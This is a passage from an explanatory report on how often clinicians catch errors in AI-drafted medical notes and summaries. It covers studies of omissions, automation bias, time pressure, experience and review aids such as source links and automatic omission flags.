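Thirty-six of the 56 users (64%) had seen at least one clinically relevant error. The questionnaire defined this kind of error as one that could have affected a patient's diagnosis, treatment, follow-up or safety if it had gone into the record, such as a wrong dose or an invented finding. Those 36 users said they checked 74% of outputs, compared with 64% among users who had never seen such an error.

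Finding an error may make people more careful, but people who check more also find more errors. A survey at a single point in time can't show which came first. The 20 users who reported no errors may have had drafts without errors, or may have missed the errors.

Regular users themselves reported not fully checking about three in ten documents, so a hospital can't assume its staff read every draft closely.

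### Why the same log can fit any detection rate

An unedited draft may have been correct. In the census of three scribes, 69% of notes had no verified failure. A doctor could check one of those notes against their memory of the visit and rightly sign it unchanged, but the logged text would be the same if they had signed without looking. Heavy editing doesn't show that a clinician caught the errors either, since they can rewrite the greeting and miss a dangerously high dose. In the message study, some physicians edited a faulty draft but missed the planted error.

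Knowing how many drafts contain an error is not necessarily enough to work out how many errors clinicians catch. Suppose that 31 of every 100 notes contain an error, as in the census, and that clinicians sign 37 of the 100 unedited, which would match the Swedish figure if every unedited note had gone into the record. All 31 faulty notes could be among the 63 that clinicians edited, with every error fixed, which would be a detection rate of 100%. They could also all be among the 37 signed unedited, which would be a detection rate of zero.

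A looser definition of error narrows the range. When the census counted anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, 97% of notes had an error. At that rate, at least 34 of the 37 unedited notes would be faulty, and clinicians could have fully corrected at most 63 of the 97 faulty notes (65%). But many of those errors would be minor or arguable, and a clinician might have noticed them and decided they weren't worth changing.

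To calculate a detection rate from a log, someone has to check the final texts against the source and count the remaining errors. But a log alone can sometimes show that nobody read a draft. Most people need more than a minute to read 300 words, so a clinician who opens a note of that length and signs it five seconds later has almost certainly not read it. The Swedish scribe prevents the fastest approvals by making clinicians wait through a review period before they can transfer a note to the record. This also makes the log less informative, because a clinician who isn't reading has to wait as long as one who is.

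## What makes an error harder to catch

In tests so far, clinicians caught between a third and two-thirds of the errors. Researchers suspect several reasons for the misses, from the kind of error to the time of day the clinician reads the draft. They have rarely tested these in AI drafts by changing one factor and keeping everything else the same, so most of the evidence comes from related work, such as proofreading radiology reports or prescribing with computer alerts.

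### Missing facts and wrong facts

A reviewer can recognise a wrong statement by reading it but has to remember what a note leaves out. When the doctor of the woman with the sore knee reads "lisinopril 20 mg", the number may look wrong, but nothing in the note would remind the doctor of the black stools. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* argues that software does badly on omissions because they leave no text to point at, and the same could be true of people.

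A good note also leaves out most of what people said, so a reviewer can't treat a missing detail as a warning sign. In *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation*, Hossain, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied 45 rehabilitation sessions and the notes that therapists wrote about them. The sessions averaged 2,189 words and the notes 163, about one-thirteenth as long. Hossain and colleagues write that omissions can be difficult to detect in routine review, but they did not measure this.

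Experiments so far have not found omissions harder to catch than inaccuracies. In the patient-message study, physicians caught both about equally often. *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found much the same with 12 radiologists. Four senior radiologists, four attendings (qualified specialists) and four residents each checked 100 Chinese emergency reports written by radiologists. Fifty of the reports were correct, and the other 50 contained a total of 64 planted errors.

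| Planted error | Number | Seniors found | Attendings found | Residents found | All 12 found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted word or phrase | 12 | 75% | 67% | 44% | 62% |
| Wrong word or phrase inserted | 8 | 88% | 59% | 41% | 63% |
| Spelling | 14 | 77% | 64% | 54% | 65% |
| Wrong side of the body | 18 | 88% | 75% | 57% | 73% |
| Other, such as dates and units | 12 | 77% | 65% | 23% | 55% |
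| All errors | 64 | 81% | 68% | 45% | 65% |

Individual radiologists caught between 42% and 92% of the omissions. They raised false alarms on only 2 to 8% of the reports, so indiscriminate flagging doesn't explain the higher catch rates. On average, omissions were no harder to catch than insertions, although the comparison is rough because there were only 12 omissions and 8 insertions.

A careful reader can find these omissions from the report alone, however, because the rest of the text contradicts them. In one example, the findings describe swollen, fluid-filled sinuses, but the conclusion reads "normal study". In another, the "no" is missing from "no fracture". The physicians in the message study could likewise check the draft against the patient's symptoms, which were on the screen.

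Neither study, then, required reviewers to rely on memory. The results suggest that reviewers catch omissions about as often as wrong statements when something in front of them conflicts with the draft. The studies did not measure how often a doctor notices that a scribe left out something a patient said that morning. Having the source at hand may not be enough, since clinicians in the CARE study missed about half of the omissions even with the source document beside them. A direct test would delete a fact from some copies of a note, alter the same fact in others, and give only half of the reviewers the transcript.

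The clinicians whom Guo and colleagues interviewed sometimes remember details that the scribe left out and restore them. But they couldn't report the details they forgot, so the interviews don't show how often recall fails.

An omission can also be harder to catch when the missing fact still appears elsewhere in the note. In the corrected notes used in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, about half of the critical facts that a scribe might plausibly get wrong appeared more than once. In one test note, the researchers removed an important finding from the examination section but left it mentioned in the conclusion, and the note still read normally. A reviewer might notice the mismatch, or might see the finding in the conclusion and assume the record was complete. The researchers found no published figure on how often people catch such omissions.

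### Complicated cases

A complicated patient gives the reviewer more facts to check and more ways for them to conflict. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) varied the complexity of cases, though they studied prescriptions rather than drafts. They asked 120 Australian medical students in their last two years to prescribe for nine invented patients. Each list of medicines included one that was dangerous for that patient. The simple cases had six pieces of information, including three medicines to prescribe, and the complex ones had 17, including eight medicines.

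The students worked with correct alerts, no alerts, or misleading alerts that flagged a safe medicine instead of the dangerous one. In some of the simple cases, the software also interrupted them with a dose calculation.

| Students who missed the dangerous medicine | No alerts | Correct alerts | Misleading alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple case | 46% | 8% | 79% |
| Simple case with an interruption | 55% | 8% | 79% |
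| Complex case | 48% | 9% | 75% |

The misleading alerts greatly worsened the students' performance, even though the researchers had warned them that alerts were occasionally wrong and told them to always check the built-in drug reference. Complexity and interruptions made no clear difference.

That is evidence against a large effect of complexity, but only within a narrow range. Seventeen facts fit on one screen, while a hospital chart can run to hundreds of pages. Lyell and colleagues recruited only enough students to detect a 25-percentage-point gap between misleading alerts and no alerts, so they could easily have missed a smaller effect of complexity.

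*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, seems to contradict them, stating that people defer to software more as its output becomes harder to verify. Both findings could be right, because having more items to check doesn't make each one harder to verify. The students had more medicines to look up in the complex cases, but they could look up each one just as easily in the same reference. By contrast, a doctor who wants to confirm one date in a three-week hospital stay may have to open a dozen notes.

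The radiology results suggest that errors may be harder to catch in reports with more to describe. The 12 radiologists found 71% of the errors in X-ray reports and 59% of those in CT and MRI reports, which usually describe more. Ten of the 12 found a larger share in the X-ray reports. But the two groups of reports contained different errors, and those in the CT and MRI reports may have been subtler.

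Clinicians say that drafts for complex cases need more correction. Specialists at Irvine told Guo and colleagues that drafts missed distinctions that matter in their field, such as how active a patient's arthritis is. Others said that a draft might turn a step-by-step account of symptoms into a vague summary, or keep the first version of a patient's story after the patient had corrected it. These accounts show that complicated visits produce worse drafts, but not that reviewers miss a larger share of the errors.

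Errors seem hard to catch when a draft contains something the patient said but later corrected. If a patient says that the chest pain began on Monday and later changes this to Saturday, a draft with "Monday" will sound familiar to the doctor, because the patient did say it.

### Fluent text

Garbled words in a dictated note can alert a reader to a mistake, but a language model's clean prose lacks that warning sign. Well-organised text may also lead readers to think its author understood the case. "AI can sound like a doctor but not think like one," computer scientist Sarah Preum says in Dartmouth's account of her team's work on patient messages.

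*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, shows how persuasive wrong AI advice can be. The 44 physicians in the trial had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from GPT-4o for each. Half of them got the advice unaltered. For the other half, the researchers deliberately put errors in the advice on three cases.

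| | Correct advice | Flawed advice on three cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Top diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

The averages understate the effect of flawed advice, because half of the second group's cases came with sound advice. If those physicians scored 84.9% on the sound cases, as the other group did, they would have scored about 62% on the flawed ones. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of the participants in each group consulted the advice.

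Both groups in the trial received AI advice, so we can't tell how the physicians would have done alone. The gap between the groups combines the help one received with the harm done to the other.

The trial did not test whether fluent writing makes errors harder to catch, although NEJM Clinician calls the problem a "fluency trap". Both groups read polished prose from the same model, and only the content differed. The physicians may have trusted the flawed advice because it was well written, because it gave a complete line of reasoning towards a plausible diagnosis, or because the model had been right about the previous case. To test the effect of fluency, researchers could put the same error into a polished draft and a clumsy one and compare how many reviewers catch it.

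*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes it as plausible that fluent language makes automation bias more likely, but found no studies that tested this directly. It would be unwise to make drafts clumsier on this basis, especially since clumsy text takes longer to read and the extra time has its own effects.

### Too little time

One would expect hurried reviewers to check less and accept more. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) lists time pressure and high workload among the conditions that encourage automation bias. The results from residents who edited hospital summaries in three minutes are consistent with this, but every resident had the same time limit, so that study can't show what difference more time would have made.

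Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) varied the time available in *Stuck on Suggestions*. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 images of stained tissue. Two weeks later, the experts estimated again, this time with an AI's figure to look at. In both rounds, they did half of the images under a time limit.

The AI improved the experts' estimates overall, but at a rate of about 7%, they gave up a correct judgement of their own for a wrong one from the AI. The time limit didn't make this more frequent, but it made the experts rely more on the AI's figure and end up further from the truth when they went wrong.

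This only partly answers the question for someone reviewing a draft. A pathologist can move an estimate of 30% part of the way towards the AI's 60%, but a clinician either corrects an insulin dose of 80 units or sends it, so it isn't clear whether greater reliance on the AI would mean more missed errors. The experts had also assessed every image before seeing the AI's figure, while a clinician reviewing a patient message may see the draft before thinking about an answer.

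Rosbach and colleagues cite mixed earlier findings on time pressure. In some studies, people relied on automation more when they had to hurry, and in others they relied on it less. They may have relied on it less because consulting a machine takes time. With an AI draft, however, accepting the text is always the fastest option.

Careful proofreading is slow. Radiologists in the study by Shen and colleagues had no other task and took between 109 and 193 seconds per report, but still missed about a third of the errors.

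### Experience

More experienced reviewers catch more errors in nearly every comparison. The senior radiologists found 81% of the planted errors, and the residents found 45%. The gap was smaller in an earlier test by Gertz and colleagues, cited in *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*, where senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors in 200 reports, and attendings and residents caught 80.0%. In the Seoul study, the one physician who left the invented splint in the note was the least experienced of the six.

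These comparisons are weaker evidence than an experiment because researchers can't assign people different levels of experience. Senior doctors differ from residents in other ways, and four senior doctors is a small sample. But the pattern is consistent. Experience helps because a reviewer who knows the usual dose, or what normally follows from a finding, will notice when the text departs from it.

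Experience protects clinicians less against errors when a machine has already suggested an answer. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms (X-rays used to look for breast cancer) with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

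| Mammograms rated correctly | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists performed almost equally well when the AI's suggestions were correct. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced group was right more than twice as often as the least experienced, but still got more than half of the cases wrong. A hospital that tests its reviewers only on correct drafts could therefore conclude that seniority makes no difference.

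A reviewer's confidence in a draft is a less reliable guide to its accuracy, because that confidence may come from how convincing the draft is. In the pathology experiment, experts who were more confident in their unaided estimates relied less on the AI, while those who felt more confident when using the AI relied on it more.

The job of reviewing discharge summaries often falls to the most junior doctors on the ward, who on this evidence are the least likely to notice errors in them.

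### Delay between visit and review

Delaying review probably matters most for omissions like the black stools, because once the transcript is gone, the doctor can catch them only from memory. A dose recorded in the chart is as easy to check in the evening as right after the visit.

None of the studies described so far varied how long clinicians waited before checking a note. NHS England's advice to check notes promptly is sensible, but it is based on general knowledge about memory rather than on measurements showing that clinicians catch fewer errors after a delay.

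Waiting to review a note could even have a small benefit. People who know exactly what a text should say sometimes read what they expect instead of what is there, which is why writers put a manuscript aside before proofreading it. A doctor fresh from the consultation might skim over a missing "not" that a colleague would catch. A simple experiment could test this by having doctors review half of their notes immediately and half at the end of the day, with the same kinds of planted error in both.

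### Rare errors

AHRQ warns that if AI models rarely err, clinicians may become less vigilant over time and miss the few errors that do occur. Psychologists have found a similar effect in visual search, where people looking for a target, such as a weapon in an X-rayed bag, miss it more often when it rarely appears.

A baggage screener knows what a weapon looks like, but a clinician reading a draft has to look for any kind of error in any sentence. That might make rare errors even harder to catch, but it also means we can't assume the exact miss rates from screening apply to drafts.

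Most tests of proofreading contain far more errors than real work does. Shen and colleagues put errors in half of their reports. When they ran their best model on 800 real reports, it found 117 genuine errors, or about 15 per 100 reports, compared with 64 per 100 in the test. They warn that detection rates from the test don't predict what radiologists would catch in routine practice.

Clinicians don't always become suspicious when errors are frequent, either. In the mammogram experiment, 30% of the later suggestions were wrong, and the radiologists still followed many of the wrong ones. The ten correct suggestions at the start may have earned their trust, or the radiologists may not have realised how often the later ones were wrong. Clinicians may also not realise how often AI drafts are wrong, because they seldom learn about errors they have missed.

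If clinicians do become less vigilant as drafts improve, a better model will bring less benefit. Suppose 1,000 drafts contain ten serious errors and clinicians catch two-thirds of them, so about three reach patients. If a new model halves the number of errors to five, but clinicians relax and catch only a third, about three still reach patients. But if the new model made only two serious errors per 1,000 drafts, patients would be safer even if nobody checked the drafts.

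### The dispute over relying on vigilance

*The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark* (Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter, 2024) argues that human vigilance is too unreliable to keep AI in health care safe. It supports keeping review and suggests designing systems to make clinicians' vigilance more effective.

Official advice relies heavily on that vigilance. The US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI output before anyone acts on it (BMJ, 2026). BMJ objects that this adds a duty of oversight for people already working at the limits of their time and attention. Christopher Myers, a professor at Johns Hopkins, and two co-authors make a similar complaint about AI that assists doctors. In Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025), Myers calls the burden on physicians "immense, almost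 superhuman".

The Boston team that studied replies to cancer patients saw risks in unedited drafts, but concluded that AI drafting can reduce doctors' workload and inform patients better, provided a clinician reviews each reply before it is sent. According to TechTarget, the team thinks clinicians are needed to add instructions for the patient.

Their best argument is that the discouraging experiments did not involve real patients. Medical students prescribed for invented patients, and physicians answered invented messages. A doctor who is treating a real patient, knows the history and is responsible for the note has more reason to check the draft and more information to check it against. The clinicians Guo and colleagues interviewed corrected serious mistakes in their drafts, partly to protect themselves legally. Trained people can also be very good at catching errors. One senior radiologist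 found 60 of the 64 planted errors and raised false alarms on only 2% of the reports.

Skilled reviewers can catch most errors, at least when looking for them is their only task, which is a fair objection to treating the one-third detection rate as a fact about doctors. The evidence on whether they do so in daily practice is less reassuring. Some physicians signed notes they had dictated about their own patients without filling in the conspicuous blanks.

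Training alone may not be enough to protect clinicians from AI errors. The 44 physicians in the flawed-advice trial had been taught to question AI output, but errors in the advice still lowered their scores. Both groups had the same training, so the trial didn't measure how much worse untrained physicians would have done. A course in which doctors practised on drafts with planted errors and then saw what they had missed might work better than 20 hours of general instruction.

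Whether a catch rate is acceptable depends largely on how serious the missed errors are. A clinic might accept reviewers who catch four in five mistakes if the ones they miss are clumsy phrases and wrong visit dates. At that rate, though, one in five tenfold insulin overdoses would still reach a patient. Even senior specialists caught only four in five errors when reviewing was their sole task.

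## Source links, automatic flags and other help for reviewers

To correct an error in a draft, a clinician has to suspect it, find the relevant part of the chart or transcript, compare it with the draft and change the text. Source links shorten the search. Automatic flags mark possible errors, and some also point to passages in the source that the draft left out. With either aid, the clinician still has to compare the draft with the source and make the correction.

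### Links from a statement to its source

A source link connects a statement in the draft to the chart entry or line of transcript behind it. Suppose the note about the woman with the sore knee had such links. Clicking on "lisinopril 20 mg" would bring up the line where she gave her dose as 10 mg, and her doctor could correct it within seconds. The sentence about stomach ulcers would have no link, or a link to an unrelated line, and either should make the doctor suspicious. But the links wouldn't show that the note omits the most important fact, her black stools, because they are attached only to statements in the draft.

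NYU Langone added source links to its AI drafts after a study there by Small and colleagues, in which residents left more false statements in AI-drafted hospital summaries than in physicians' text. Every fact in a draft now links to the clinical note it came from, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'*. Subramanian and Rosner (2025), in *Advancing Toward Clinical Deployment of AI-Generated Discharge Summaries*, call this a key feature because it makes it easier for busy clinicians to find and verify statements. That is plausible, but the study tested drafts without links, so we can't tell from it whether links help. NYU also plans a randomised trial that will give the drafting tool to only some clinicians, but the trial won't isolate the effect of links if every draft has them.

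Stanford's drafting system, MedAgentBrief, builds the links while it writes. Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues (2026), in *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, describe the process:

1. A model drafts a summary from the admission note and the last progress note.
2. It works through the other progress notes in date order, adds the important information from each, and tags every new statement with the number of the note it came from.
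3. A final pass looks for unsupported claims and corrects them, and the software connects each tag to the full note.

Because a model writes the tags, a tag could point to the wrong note. Grolleau and colleagues measured how many of the most important facts the summaries included, but not how many tags were correct. Senior physicians first picked three key facts for each of 30 hospital stays. Summaries that GPT-4o wrote from a single prompt contained 48% of these facts, and the MedAgentBrief process raised this to 65%. Summaries with source tags still missed about a third of the key facts, although some other models did better.

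Eleven Stanford physicians then used MedAgentBrief with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for ten weeks, according to TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*. They gave feedback on 100 summaries and reported omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and hallucinations in two. The omissions included discharge plans for stable chronic conditions and doubts about the diagnosis. The researchers described the omissions as "identifiable during physician review", but the count includes only those the physicians noticed. The pilot had no comparison group that reviewed summaries without source links.

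Source links also help only if reviewers open them. In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* (2025), Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues had eight physicians answer 19 questions about each of eight patients with heart failure. For some patients the physicians had only the chart, and for others they also had an AI summary that listed references to the source notes at the end. When they had a summary, they relied on it alone for 69.5% of the questions. They liked the references, but some suggested showing a statement's reference when the reader hovers over it, to avoid scrolling to the end.

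Relying on the summaries seems to have been reasonable, since the physicians answered 86.7% of questions correctly with access to a summary and 88.1% without. But Verma and colleagues didn't plant any errors, so we don't know whether a wrong statement would have led anyone to check the references. They also didn't test summaries without references.

A link can mislead even a reviewer who opens it if the source is wrong. For example, if a doctor had signed the note with the invented family history, a later link to that note would seem to support the error. Links to a transcript also stop working once the organisation deletes the transcript, which NHS England allows after sign-off.

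### How CARE decides what to flag

Software can look for omissions by starting from the source instead of the draft. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, built a system that puts red flags on sentences in the draft that the source may not support, and blue flags on sentences in the source that seem important and missing from the draft.

To place the blue flags, an OpenAI model called GPT-5-mini rates every source sentence five times for importance and for whether the draft covers it. CARE averages the ratings into two scores from 0 to 1, and flags a sentence only if both scores reach their thresholds. These examples come from a consultation with a 58-year-old man who has heart failure:

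| What the doctor or patient said | Importance | Missing from the draft | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| A greeting | 0.00 | 1.00 | No |
| The doctor prescribes two heart drugs | 1.00 | 0.00 | No |
| The doctor notes that he has no vision problems | 0.50 | 1.00 | Yes |
| He says he has been diligent with his medication | 0.90 | 0.10 | Yes |

The greeting is missing from the draft but unimportant, and the draft already includes the prescriptions, which are important. The last flag is a false alarm because the draft recorded that he took his medication. The thresholds here were low, at 0.15 for importance and 0.05 for absence. CARE flagged six of the conversation's 38 turns, including the only two real omissions.

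CARE sets the thresholds on documents in which a larger model, GPT-5, has already labelled the omissions, using a human-written summary as a guide to what matters. For each document, it calculates:

share missed = omissions without a flag ÷ all omissions

The method starts with the loosest pair of thresholds, which flags the whole source, and tries stricter pairs in a fixed order. It stops when the data no longer support 95% confidence that the average share missed is at most 15%. From the pairs that passed, it picks the one with the fewest flags. A hospital could set a limit below 15% and accept more flags.

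The limit holds only on average across documents, and it depends on GPT-5's labels. Two clinicians independently labelled 15 clinic conversations. CARE missed 6.7% of the omissions according to one clinician's labels and 21.0% according to the other's.

The number of flags may be a bigger problem. CARE flagged 29% of the source sentences in clinic conversations, but 62% in one collection of hospital records and 66% in another, which averaged 236 flagged sentences per patient. A reviewer who followed up every flag would reread most of the chart, which is the work the draft was supposed to save.

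### What three clinicians did with the flags

Bedi and colleagues tested an earlier version of CARE in a small randomised study in March and April 2026. Three clinicians, all co-authors, each reviewed 25 drafts alongside the source. They highlighted important source content missing from the draft and edited the draft. The drafts came with flags in 37 of the 75 reviews, chosen at random.

| Average per review | Without flags | With flags |
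|---|---|---|
| Omissions that the clinician highlighted or CARE flagged | 50.4% | 79.0% |
| Omissions that the clinician highlighted | 50.4% | 60.3% |
| Omissions that CARE flagged | none | 56.7% |
| Omission flags shown | none | 25.1 |
| Minutes spent | 11.4 | 11.3 |

The study's main result, a rise from 50.4% to 79.0%, overstates how useful the flags were because it counts every flagged omission as covered, whether or not the clinician did anything about it. A clinician who ignored the draft would still have scored 56.7%. The clinicians' own highlights are a better measure of detection, and they rose by ten percentage points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

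The flags didn't clearly improve the finished summaries either. In an automated check of 70 edited summaries, editing reduced the omission rate by about 12 percentage points both with and without flags. The flags drew clinicians' attention to more omissions, but there is no evidence that clinicians added more of the missing facts to the summaries.

Only 17.7% of CARE's flags matched GPT-5's labels, or four or five of the 25 flags in a typical review. The clinicians' own highlights matched even less often, at 15.2%, and clinicians highlighted about half of the sentences that CARE flagged. Some of the apparent false alarms were therefore probably useful, and the labels may have been too narrow.

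The flags didn't make the reviews longer, but these reviews were already unusually long. Clinicians who used the Swedish scribe spent a median of 93 seconds editing, which would allow less than four seconds for each of 25 flags.

### Why LLM judges overlook missing facts

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (August 2026), from the same team as the census of three scribes, tested whether an LLM judge can catch omissions at all. Its benchmark consists of 500 pairs of notes, and the notes in each pair are identical except for a single error planted in one of them. The main test used 495 pairs, 293 with a missing fact and 202 with an added or altered one.

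Eight versions of a judge assessed both notes in each pair. The researchers calculated how often each version gave the faulty note the lower score, counting a tie as half, so guessing would score 0.5. The versions scored 0.79 to 0.94 on wrong statements but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. The team's own commercial judge was also weaker on omissions, scoring 0.52 compared with 0.89 on wrong statements.

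In a clinic, the judge has only one note, with no correct version to compare it with. The two versions of the judge that flagged the most omissions caught 40% and 42% of the notes with an omission, but they also flagged 32% of the correct notes. Asking the judge eight times, changing its instructions and having software rewrite the prompt changed how many notes it flagged, but did not make it usefully better at distinguishing notes with omissions from correct ones.

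The researchers think judges overlook omissions because there is no text to point at. If so, judges should do better with a list of specific facts to look for.

### Checking the note against a list of facts

The remedy in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* turns one open question into many closed ones:

1. A model lists the clinically important facts in the transcript, about 39 on average, without seeing the note.
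2. Another model removes duplicates and unsupported items, and grades each remaining fact as critical, supporting or peripheral.
3. The judge checks for each fact separately and decides whether the note contains it fully, partly or not at all.
4. The software takes a second look at the facts that the judge marked as absent.
5. It flags the note if any critical fact is still absent.

For the woman with the sore knee, the list would include "black stools on two days last week". The judge would not find that in the note, and the flag could show the doctor the missing symptom.

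The last step matters because one missing fact among 38 hardly changes a note's overall score. Correct notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts on average, compared with 92.9% for notes with a planted omission. In one part of the test, flagging notes with a low overall score caught 7.6% of the omissions, while flagging any missing critical fact caught 20.6% with the same number of false alarms.

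The researchers also tested a cheaper method, a single prompt that tells the model to list the facts and check them all. Software that rewrites prompts automatically produced this prompt, which worked only when the model had room to reason at length.

| | Fact by fact | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission that it flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Notes with a critical omission that it flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
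| Correct notes that it flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| What the reviewer gets | The missing fact | A score |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |

The single prompt catches more, but its flag indicates only that something may be missing, so the doctor has to reread the transcript to find it. The fact-by-fact method costs about ten times as much but gives the doctor a specific fact to confirm.

Neither method replaces a check for wrong statements. The fact-by-fact method would miss the invented family history, because it checks only for facts listed from the transcript. Both methods also usually miss an omission when a fact left out of one part of the note appears in full in another, because the judge finds it there. Of 57 such notes, the fact-by-fact method flagged none and the single prompt flagged four.

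The rates were very different on real scribe output. The researchers ran both methods on 261 notes from the census by Fox and colleagues, 87 of which had a verified omission. The fact-by-fact method flagged 51.7% of those 87 and 22.4% of the others, while the single prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2%. Some of the apparent false alarms may be correct, because real notes leave out many facts and the census used a strict standard. After the researchers reset the single prompt's threshold, it flagged 32.2% of the notes with an omission and 5.2% of the others. A clinic would have to use its own notes to set the threshold.

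No clinician reviewed drafts with these flags, so the figures measure how many errors the software finds, not how many a doctor would then fix. The 24.6% and 36.9% are close to the share of errors that physicians caught in the message study. Software with that detection rate could still help a lot if it found errors that doctors miss.

### Learning what matters from old summaries

A list of facts is useful only if it includes the ones a doctor would consider important, and a model may select different ones. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) judged importance by what doctors had included in their own summaries. For 5,000 hospital stays, they had GPT-5-mini label which of 2.9 million source sentences the doctor had included in the summary. They then trained a small model on part of this data to predict which sentences a doctor would include.

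For a new patient, the small model picks the 100 sentences a doctor would be most likely to include. A language model checks whether the draft covers each one, and OmitEHR shows the reviewer any that are missing. Checking one summary took under 20 seconds and cost 3 to 13 cents.

For each of 25 summaries written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, two clinicians judged the top ten suggestions from OmitEHR and the top ten from a comparison system in which GPT-5-mini rated importance directly. They didn't know which system had made which suggestion.

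| | OmitEHR | Model rates importance |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions that at least one clinician confirmed | 141 of 250 (56.4%) | 83 of 250 (33.2%) |
| Suggestions that both clinicians confirmed | 71 of 250 (28.4%) | 17 of 250 (6.8%) |
| Average confirmed by at least one, per summary | 5.64 | 3.32 |
| Summaries with an omission that both confirmed | 24 of 25 | 12 of 25 |

More than half of OmitEHR's suggestions seemed worthwhile to at least one clinician, so a reviewer would waste less time on its suggestions than on the comparison system's. But the clinicians agreed on only half of the confirmed omissions. Each suggestion came with a short explanation from a language model, which may have made it more persuasive. Lin and colleagues included no suggestions they knew to be wrong, so they couldn't measure how readily the clinicians accepted bad ones.

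The study measured how many suggestions were right, but not what share of all omissions OmitEHR found. To measure that share, clinicians would have had to read each record in full, about 580 sentences per stay. OmitEHR also learns from doctors' habits, so it may miss facts that doctors often leave out by mistake.

### Whether flags discourage searching

Flags could make review worse if clinicians check the flagged passages and skim the rest. The prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues gives some reason to worry, since students with misleading alerts caught the dangerous medicine less than half as often as students without alerts.

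The CARE study found no such effect. Its flags covered 56.7% of the omissions. Clinicians with flags found another 22.3% themselves, about half of the unmarked 43.3%. Clinicians without flags also found about half. Reviewers with flags edited unflagged hallucinations (58%) about as often as flagged ones (51%).

This evidence is reassuring but weak. The three clinicians co-wrote the paper and were told to search for missing content. Most of the flags also looked wrong according to GPT-5's labels, so the clinicians had little reason to rely on them. A tool with few false alarms could do more harm because clinicians might trust it more.

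Trusting the absence of a flag would be a mistake even with the fact-by-fact method, which raises fewer flags than the other fact-list method. Suppose 150 of 1,000 notes have an important omission, about the share in the census. At its benchmark rates, the fact-by-fact method would flag 37 of those 150 notes and 23 of the other 850. Of the 940 notes without a flag, 113 (12%) would have an important omission, compared with 15% of all notes.

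Flags could still be worthwhile even if clinicians checked somewhat less carefully for other omissions. Suppose a clinician catches a third of omissions alone, then gets flags for a quarter of all omissions. If the clinician fixes every flagged omission, the flags do net harm only if the clinician catches fewer than 11% of the rest. In the CARE study, however, clinicians highlighted only about two-thirds of the flagged omissions. If the clinician fixes only two-thirds, that threshold rises to 22%. A drop as steep as the one among Lyell's students would take the clinician from 33% to about 15%, so the flags would help if the clinician fixed every flagged omission but do net harm if the clinician fixed two-thirds.

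### Training, checklists, pauses and second readers

Without new software, clinics could also change how people review by adding training, a checklist, a forced pause or a second reader. None of the studies described so far compared reviewers given one of these with reviewers who weren't.

**Training.** William Small, who led the NYU study, told Becker's Hospital Review that users need to know what types of error AI makes and how convincing it can be. NYU has made education a priority. All ten residents in its study had training in the hospital's quality standard, so there was no untrained group for comparison. Small and colleagues cite earlier work in which teaching improved the notes doctors write themselves, but writing notes is a different skill from finding errors in a finished draft.

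It is also unclear what a course should teach. *Regulating the drafting fiction*, an analysis of official guidance on AI scribes, found that the documents rely on clinicians to verify the text but have no single definition of verification. Manitoba's medical regulator, for example, tells doctors to "verify and validate" AI text before it enters the record, while an Australian commission emphasises responsibility for the summary's quality and accuracy.

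**Checklists.** NYU's four-part standard served as a short checklist that included removing hallucinations. Nobody knows how many more hallucinations the residents would have left in the AI drafts without it. A more specific list might do better. Verma and colleagues organised their summaries around a fixed set of heart failure items, so a reader could notice an empty entry. They mention other evidence that checklists reduce errors, but didn't test their summaries without the list.

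Grolleau and colleagues propose a personal checklist in which the clinician names a few facts that the summary must include, and ten language models vote on whether each one is there. In their test, the models' votes agreed with a panel of seven physicians at least as well as a single physician did (0.81 compared with 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement). The checklist could catch a draft that leaves out something the doctor remembers, but a doctor who has forgotten the black stools wouldn't put them on the list.

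**Forced pauses.** The Swedish scribe makes clinicians wait before they can transfer a note to the record. Sanmark and colleagues didn't compare the scribe with a version that had no wait, so we can't tell whether clinicians use the time to read the note.

**Second readers.** The best evidence for a second reader comes from dictated notes, where professional transcriptionists removed 91% of the clinically significant errors before the physicians saw the text. The comparison was not randomised, and correcting such notes was the transcriptionists' whole job. Two clinicians who each caught a third of the errors in an AI draft would together catch 56% if their misses were unrelated. The real figure would probably be lower, because an error that is hard for one doctor tends to be hard for another, and each may check less carefully knowing that someone else will look. The benefit would also depend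 heavily on who the second reader was. Without flags, the three clinicians in the CARE study found 70%, 63% and 20% of the omissions.

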